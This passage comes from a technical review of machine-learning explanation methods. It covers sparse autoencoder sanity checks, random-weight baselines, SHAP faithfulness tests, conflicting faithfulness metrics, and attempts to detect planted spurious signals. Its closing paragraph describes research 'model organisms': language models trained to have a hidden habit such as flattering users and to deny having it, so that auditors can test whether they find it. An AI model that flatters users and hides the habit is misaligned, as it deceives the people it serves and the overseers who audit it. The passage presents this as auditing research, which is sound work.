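ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The vectors $d_j$ form the dictionary, which may have 32 times as many entries as $h$ has numbers. Training minimises

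$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big].$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the strengths, which favours using few entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries. Researchers call an entry, together with its strength, a feature. To name a feature, they usually collect the passages in which it is strongest and have a language model describe what those passages have in common.

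This objective rewards a compact description of the activations and does not depend on the original network's output. The most compact description may not match how the network works. Suppose two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, of length 1 and at right angles, are always active together with strength 1. Two separate entries give a penalty of 2. A single merged entry, $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength $\sqrt{2}$, rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged entry, even if the next layer responds only to $d_1$.

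Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well autoencoders recover directions that are known in advance. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four popular designs. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, each design accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, that best design recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So autoencoders can recover the true directions, but reconstructing the activations well doesn't show that they have.

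### Random networks and random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, if there are any. Researchers can still apply the test that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps, which checks whether a method gives different results for a trained network than for one that has learned nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomized models, and had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. In many settings, particularly for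 the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance.

A possible explanation is that the text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve this sparsity in its activations. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

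In the trained models, however, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which description scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and in which autoencoders found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust the usual score, but it doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

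Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They used Gemma-2-2B, whose activations at the layer they studied have 2,304 numbers, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. One baseline fixed every dictionary entry at a random direction. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third, called "soft-frozen", let the entries change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

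| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |
| Probing with the single best feature | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

These figures come from two autoencoder designs at several levels of sparsity, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

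The soft-frozen baseline did about as well as full training, but it is misleading to call it random. A cosine of 0.8 lets each entry turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, so its learned component can be as large as 0.6. That is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines were clearly worse at rebuilding activations and editing facts. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite the study as showing that random baselines match trained autoencoders on probing and causal editing, but for editing, only the soft-frozen baseline did.

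The result for probing is more damaging. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and among that many random directions, some will line up with the concept by chance. A researcher who finds a "sentiment feature" this way has learned little about whether the dictionary reflects the network. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how the field evaluates autoencoders, but they don't reject autoencoders themselves.

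### Do scores for features predict their effects?

Finding a feature does not show what it does, and researchers often use attribution scores to choose the important ones. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested those scores against interventions. They ran GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on sentences from film reviews and used an autoencoder to rewrite its layer-7 activations in terms of 32,768 features. They then trained a linear probe on the features, and it distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 76 per cent accuracy. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.

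For the causal test, they took the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5 per cent of the validation sentences. They strengthened each one at the end of the sentence and recorded how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. Rank correlations between the scores and these changes were:

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
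|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values were weakly related to how much a feature mattered and unrelated to whether it made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. The probe's weights were more closely related to the direction of a feature's effect, but almost unrelated to its size. The two larger correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but neither is strong. A rank correlation of 0.256 accounts for under 7 per cent of the variation in ranks, and one of 0.410 for about 17 per cent.

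SHAP's failure on direction may owe a lot to averaging. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, the SHAP score of feature $j$ in one sentence is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j),$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average strength in a background sample. Take a weight of 2 and a feature that has strength 1 in a tenth of sentences and 0 in the rest. It scores 1.8 when active and −0.2 when inactive, and the average is $0.1 \times 1.8 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0$. In practice the average won't be exactly 0, but its sign will depend mostly on small differences between the two samples of sentences. Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem. Among active features, they correlated with the direction of the effect at 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. That is better, though still weak.

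Also, the SHAP scores describe the probe, which the researchers trained, whereas the intervention's effects come from GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if the probe and GPT-2 use different features. The study is therefore better evidence against using an explanation of a probe to explain the language model than against SHAP in general.

When the researchers used a small neural network as the probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but the direction of the effects was still unpredictable. The researchers also tested the scores on sentences they had edited, so they knew which features should matter. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment,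 the AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing. These results come from one small model and one pair of words, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

### Are neurons already legible?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because a network's individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. If most neurons could be interpreted directly, there would be less need for a second network to interpret them.

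Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped to shape the older view, argued on 15 October 2026 that neural networks are "already clean". Cammarata made the claim after an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly.

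*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that automated measures rated these descriptions about as highly as a human expert's. In that sense, a large model's neurons were readable by 2024. But these descriptions, like those of autoencoder features, concern when a neuron or feature is active, and Heap and colleagues got good scores for features of untrained networks. An audit of neurons would therefore be more persuasive if the same procedure gave clearly worse results on a copy of the model with random weights.

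Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons. Even if nine out of ten neuron descriptions were right, nearly 46,000 would be wrong, and someone tracing a particular answer would have to know whether any of the misdescribed neurons were involved.

Neurons do have an advantage over autoencoder features because they are part of the network's own computation. A researcher can switch one off and run the model without first replacing the model's activations with an imperfect reconstruction. With autoencoder features, Xie and Al-Moubayed had to compare each edited activation with an unedited reconstruction to separate the effect of the edit from that of the reconstruction error. A researcher can directly test a neuron description such as "active on expressions of praise" by predicting what the model will write with that neuron switched off, then running it.

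## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers have no correct explanations to check against, so they usually measure faithfulness by changing the input, running the network again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. This involves choices similar to those in the explanation methods themselves, such as what to replace a missing feature with. Two sensible measures can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

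### Removing features or keeping only a few

Some explanations simply name the important features. Let $R$ be the named set and $s(x)$ the network's score for the class it predicted. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without those features and $x_R$ for the input with only those features. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R).$$

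A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important features should lower the model's score, and low sufficiency, because those features should support the prediction on their own. To apply either measure to attribution scores, researchers usually take the highest-scoring features as $R$.

An explanation can do as well as possible on one measure and as badly as possible on the other. If either savings or a guarantor is enough for the maximum loan score of 1, an explanation that names only savings has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, no better than naming nothing. If the applicant needs both, the same explanation has a perfect comprehensiveness of 1 but the worst possible sufficiency, also 1.

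Deletion and insertion curves, which Kavak and Wachinger used to compare baselines, test a whole ranking. If $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring of $d$ features, the areas under the curves are roughly

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} s(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} s(x_{S_k}).$$

A good ranking has a low deletion value and a high insertion value.

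All four measures, like occlusion, LIME and SHAP, assume that the network's response to an incomplete input shows how much the missing parts mattered, so a measure can repeat a method's mistake. If a grey square disrupts a classifier's output wherever it appears, occlusion will give high scores to patches that don't matter, and a deletion test with grey squares will seem to confirm those scores. Sufficiency and the early steps of insertion are especially prone to this because they run the network on inputs with almost everything missing.

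### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity tests whether attribution scores $\phi$ predict how much the output will change. It draws a change $I$ from a chosen distribution $\mu$, subtracts it from the input, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Low values are good. This is close to the agreement condition, averaged over many interventions, but nothing in the formula checks validity.

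The choice of $\mu$ also determines which explanation wins. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the scores with the lowest possible infidelity:

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x) - s(x-I))\big].$$

This is a linear regression of the output's changes on the input's changes, much like the one LIME fits. If $\mu$ switches off one feature at a time, the best scores are the occlusion scores. If $\mu$ adds a tiny amount of independent noise to every feature, the best scores are very nearly the gradient. The choice of $\mu$ therefore largely determines which method ranks best.

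### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers use an explanation method to rank the features of every example, remove the top $k$ per cent, and train a new network on what is left. They train another after removing the same share at random, and compare the two networks' accuracy:

$$\text{ROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}(k) - \text{accuracy}_{\phi}(k).$$

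A large positive difference counts as success. A companion test, KAR, retrains with only the top features kept, and accuracy should stay high. Both tests take a lot of compute because every value of $k$ requires new training runs, so researchers have applied them only at small scale.

Retraining makes the altered examples familiar, but it tests a different network from the one that the method explained. For example, if a lender stores income as both an annual and a monthly figure, and its network reads only the annual one, the correct explanation names the annual figure. After that figure is removed, a new network can learn from the monthly one and be just as accurate. Removing one of the two figures at random doesn't reduce accuracy either, so the correct explanation scores 0. Like SHAP with conditional replacement, ROAR measures what information the data contain about the answer, which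 can differ from the information a particular network uses.

### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which three measures each prefer a different explanation. Their model has four abstract features, which could be income, savings, a guarantor and credit history. An applicant's score depends on which of them the model receives:

| Fields kept | Score |
|---|---|
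| All four | 20 |
| All but income | 8 |
| All but savings | 17 |
| All but guarantor | 18 |
| All but credit history | 19 |
| Income and savings | 1 |
| Savings and guarantor | 7 |
| Guarantor and credit history | 6 |
| Income and credit history | 5 |

Three explanations score the fields in the order income, savings, guarantor, credit history. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scoring fields, and infidelity switches off one field at a time.

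| Explanation | Two highest fields | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, savings | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | Savings, guarantor | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | Guarantor, credit history | 28 | 14 | 19 |

B does better than C on sufficiency, because the model gives 7 with only B's two fields, a loss of 13, and 6 with only C's, a loss of 14. C does better than B on comprehensiveness, because removing C's fields lowers the model's score by 19, to 1, while removing B's lowers it by only 15, to 5. A does best on infidelity, since the score it assigns each field is exactly how far the model's score falls when that field alone is removed. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a field never lowers its score.

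Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Because one pair is enough, the definition doesn't show how often measures conflict in practice, but experiments suggest that conflicts are common. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues reported disagreement on tabular classification problems in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). Sarpong and Commey cite tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which one measure often ranked a method highest while another ranked it lowest.

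### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different things, so it is a mistake to look for the most accurate one. They rewrote eight measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs, what counts as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. Some of the measures test whether scores predict changes in the output. Others test whether the output depends on the named features, or whether those features are enough by themselves. The explanation "savings and guarantor" could mean that the output depends on those two features or that they are enough by themselves, and only one of these claims may be true.

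That explains the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well. But not every difference between measures comes from a difference in purpose, because a measure can also test the right claim badly, for example by using inputs that confuse the network. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the reference for removed features, could reflect either a difference in purpose or a flaw in the test.

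They recommend deciding what an explanation claims in the setting where people will use it, choosing a measure to match, and publishing the reasons. They try this on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The procedure computes Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant and reports the factors with the largest values. The official interpretation of the US rule includes an example method that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. A notice should also help applicants see where they fell short. Both considerations favour a reference just above the threshold. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile at the 75th percentile of every field, counted in the favourable direction.

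The legal setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would put credit history and credit use first in the earlier example, but it would miss both when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. The advice therefore narrows the choice of measure but leaves part of it open.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Researchers can also test both methods and measures on data in which no feature should matter. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave each a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on 8,000 sequences. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new sequences.

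The researchers then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. If position does not affect a method's ranking, its top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. The table shows the distance from an even spread for the strings of full stops and commas, where 0 means even and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
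| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| A version of SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Some methods also favoured particular tokens. On sequences of distinct punctuation marks, the distance for plain gradients was 0.34 with BERT and 0.56 with ModernBERT.

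Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't detect any of this. On the punctuation data, all six methods averaged between −0.07 and 0.01 on these measures, and plain gradients scored 0.00 on both. A sufficiency of 0 would normally count as excellent. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures can't reveal such preferences in models that have failed to learn their task.

The averages may have been close to 0 simply because the labels were random. Kamp and colleagues describe the measures as changes in the probability of the true label. With random labels, its rises and falls should roughly cancel over many examples, even if removing a token had a large effect each time.

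The preferences are also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they may seem. The data would suggest an even spread, but a network trained on noise still computes something and may actually respond more to its first token. The methods gave different results for the same networks, so the preferences can't come from the networks alone. But the methods also measure different things, so their results could differ even if each method were faithful.

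Preferences for certain positions also appeared in models that had learned their task. Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise texts about causes, which both did almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, and the data included all six orders of those sentences, so no position should have been favoured overall. BERT's explanations still leaned slightly towards the last sentence. ModernBERT's explanations of causal texts were 0.11 from an even spread with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

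In the random-label experiments, the method whose chosen positions differed most from those of the other methods was always the one furthest from an even spread. This is a reason to distrust an outlier, but some of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from it will also be far from them.

### Networks that follow a known rule

Measures are easier to trust when researchers know what a network must have learned. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. In one language, a string is correct only if its first two symbols match. They then checked whether methods that score pairs of features ranked the pair connected by the rule above other pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

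Scores depended on the combination of method and baseline. When the methods replaced missing symbols with zeros, none scored above 0.83. When they used symbols from correct strings, several scored 1.00, including a version of Integrated Gradients for pairs. With symbols from incorrect strings, that version fell to 0.31, while another method, Archipelago, rose from 0.24 to 1.00. In a language of nested brackets, swapping each bracket for the other type gave the best results.

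Jumelet and Zuidema then turned to RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The zero baseline gave some of the highest scores, so the results from artificial languages didn't predict which baselines would do best. But researchers don't know the right answer for a natural task, as they do for an artificial one. The test for English assumed that each word should interact most with the word it depends on grammatically, and RoBERTa may not work that way.

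### Different explanations of one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers also found that leading methods often disagree.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show four sets of feature scores for a 12-feature model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. For a typical credit-risk model, they also found that a single method could produce more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

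Sarpong and Commey respond that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. Before treating a disagreement as a finding about the model, they advise, users should check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the methods' baselines and replacement rules, and estimate the sampling error. These checks can show why two explanations differ, but users still have to decide which one answers their question.

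### Several accounts of one computation

Looking inside a network may not settle which explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network when Méloux and colleagues checked them with interventions.

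*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes an example small enough to check by hand. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

A common way to test a circuit is to set every unit outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$, and the circuit with both all pass. The first two tie for smallest, and since $A$ and $B$ play identical roles, no reasonable preference for simplicity can choose between them.

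Other interventions can separate the candidates. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. However, these tests separate the candidates only by violating validity, because they put the network in states where $A$ and $B$ differ, which no input produces. In a large trained network, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

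### Equally accurate models

Models can also reach the same predictions in different ways. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the same diabetes data. The two models performed about equally well and agreed on 94 per cent of test predictions, but their SHAP scores for a patient could differ considerably even when their predictions agreed. In a similar comparison on credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.

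As with the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues found, both explanations may be correct, because the models differ. But when a lender chooses between equally accurate models, it also chooses which reasons it will give applicants.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photos. The analysis had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for matches that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that to guard against similar errors, researchers should treat an explanation of a neural network as an estimate from limited data, report its uncertainty and test it against stated alternatives.

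The simplest alternative is a network with random weights, which Adebayo and colleagues used to test saliency maps and Heap and colleagues used to test autoencoder features. To turn the comparison into a statistical test, researchers compute some measure of success $T$ for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

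With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can be fairly cheap.

The paper applied this to linear probes, with 100 randomised copies for each task. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives random processing. The test measures how much the trained layers add, not whether a probe can read the information.

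Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Its broader proposal is to state which questions an explanation should answer and how to score the answers. If $q$ is a question drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and $D$ measures the difference between two answers, the error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's response to } q,\ e\text{'s prediction for } q)\big].$$

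Infidelity fits this form, with changes to the input as the questions and squared error as $D$. When a single explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. When several tie, researchers should report all of them, as with the three circuits above. If several explanations answer every earlier question perfectly, adding questions can break ties between them but can't create new ties.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also concedes that researchers could pick questions that favour the explanation they prefer, and asks only that they disclose the choice. Disclosure helps readers who can judge whether the questions were reasonable, but it offers less protection if whoever picks them has something to gain.

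### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A company debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation it can get, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when interests conflict, as the bank's and the applicant's do here, because the bank can choose the method, its settings, the model and the reference data. They constructed an example with two groups of people in which SHAP gave most of the credit to one feature when it compared a person with their own group, and to a different one when it compared the same person with everyone.

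Both comparisons are defensible, so the bank could truthfully answer whichever question had the most convenient answer. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. Even if they are right, some claims about the model are still true and others false, and a regulator could specify which ones a lender must report. Fixing the method, settings and reference data in advance would remove much of the lender's freedom. But the lender could still choose among equally accurate models, and an examiner would struggle to argue that an accurate model is the wrong one.

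An examiner also needs to run the model to check whether the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can do this should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by measuring approval rates for different groups on data the examiner chooses. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone involved wants the same thing. They also accept that more research is needed on how much an examiner can establish from queries alone.

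## Whether explanations reveal a fault nobody was looking for

An examiner who tests a model directly has to decide what to test. Explanations could help by revealing a fault that nobody suspected, but this is harder than confirming a suspicion. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can compute an attribution map for a watermarked image and see whether it highlights the watermark. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across the right image by luck and then notice that something is odd.

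Suppose a network scores X-rays for arthritis as

$$s = d + 3t,$$

where $d$ summarises the signs of disease in the joint, and $t$ is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag and 0 otherwise. On an untagged X-ray, Integrated Gradients with an untagged baseline gives all the credit to the joint. That is correct, and a sound network with $s = d$ would get the same map. If 5 per cent of X-rays carry the tag and the engineer inspects 20 at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them has it. If only 1 per cent carry it, the chance is 82 per cent. A perfectly faithful method can therefore miss the fault.

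### Networks with a planted signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks in which they had planted a fault. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they added a signal to the training images of one class: a text tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background.

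To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{marked class with the signal} \mid \text{another class without it}).$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The study covered three families of explanation methods. The first was feature attribution, represented by plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The second was a concept method called TCAV, which requires the user to collect images that show a concept, such as a wrist. TCAV trains a linear probe to recognise the concept in the network's activations, then measures how a class's logit changes as the activations move along the probe's direction. The third family ranks training images by their estimated influence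 on the network's loss for a given input.

Adebayo and colleagues used the similarity measure SSIM to compare attribution maps. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for bone age. A useful method should score high in the first two rows and low in the others.

| Maps compared | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
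|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a marked image, and an ideal map of the signal alone | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal networks on unmarked images | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks on marked images | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

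The maps located the tag fairly well in images that contained it, but they mostly failed to locate the blur, even though the spurious networks depended on it.

The methods also produced false positives. On tagged images, maps from normal networks had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. An engineer who suspected the tag could therefore see it highlighted in the map of a network that ignored it, so these maps aren't fully reliable even for confirming a suspicion.

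The comparison on unmarked images represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning in this case. The numbers alone don't establish that, because for three of the four methods the maps from spurious and normal networks were only weakly similar. But an engineer usually has no normal network to compare against, and a map that differs from a normal network's doesn't necessarily point to a tag.

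TCAV distinguished spurious networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, the two kinds of network gave similar results. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps. The researchers also tried a program that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images they tested.

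Ranking training images worked if the inspected image contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked images then contained it too. But someone had to choose such an image first. One common quality measure is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the input's own class. This share improved in spurious networks, which could give an engineer false confidence.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

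| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have made some of them uneasy. But their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and might not stop a hospital from using the network.

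### Data with only one useful feature

A network that relies on a tag may also use the bones, so a map that highlights both could be correct. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a test by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah that avoids this ambiguity. They first weakened every correlation between the original images in a dataset and their labels. They then added a change that did predict the label, such as blurring part of the image, adjusting the brightness or adding a watermark. A network that is highly accurate on this data has to be using the change.

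Nearly 100 per cent of the important features on a map should then lie in the altered area. No method came close to this, and most barely reached the random baseline of 50 per cent. Some fell below it in some tests. This is stronger evidence against the maps than a low similarity to an ideal map, because the network had almost nothing to use outside the altered area.

All the methods were better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had mattered. This may partly be a limit of the map format. Suppose a network labels a photo "professional" if it finds a watermark and "tourist" otherwise. Covering any patch of a tourist's photo still leaves it without a watermark, so occlusion gives every patch a score of 0. Other signals have no location. Booth gives the example of image resolution, which a person may not notice but a network can use.

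### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of a fault even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to identify which of the remaining networks were spurious. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

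| Explanation | Dataset | Square (%) | Stripe (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | dSprites | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| | 3dshapes | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential training images | dSprites | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| | 3dshapes | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Extracted concepts | dSprites | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 |
| | 3dshapes | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

They also criticised the earlier similarity measures. In an artificial test, those measures gave maps of pure noise scores between 0.965 and 0.996, and ideal maps scores between 0.990 and 1.000. The classifier's accuracy differed much more, at 51 per cent on the noise and 82 per cent on the ideal maps. This is a good reason to give little weight to the SSIM figures, but it doesn't affect the study of 200 people.

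However, the two studies mean different things by an unknown signal. The classifier received no description of the stripe, but it was trained on explanations from 70 networks that relied on the stripe. A hospital building such a detector for X-rays would first have to train networks with the fault it wanted to find. Cardozo and colleagues also did not test whether a classifier trained on one signal could detect another, which would be closer to finding a fault nobody suspects.

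The classifier may also have relied on something other than highlighted signals. On images with no stripe, from classes unrelated to it, ideal maps for spurious and clean networks would be identical, and the classifier could only guess. With real Integrated Gradients maps, it was right 69 per cent of the time on such images in dSprites and almost always in 3dshapes. Training with the stripe had apparently changed how the networks processed unrelated shapes. Cardozo and colleagues accept that a person would see no obvious sign of this, so, as with probes, the information may be present but of no use to anyone.

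### Hidden habits in language models

A language model's fault may be a habit, such as flattering users, that no single word in the input would reveal. To test whether investigators can find such faults, researchers train a model to have a known fault and often to deny having it. They call such a model a model organism. The investigator is usually another language model, which gets different tools in different runs.

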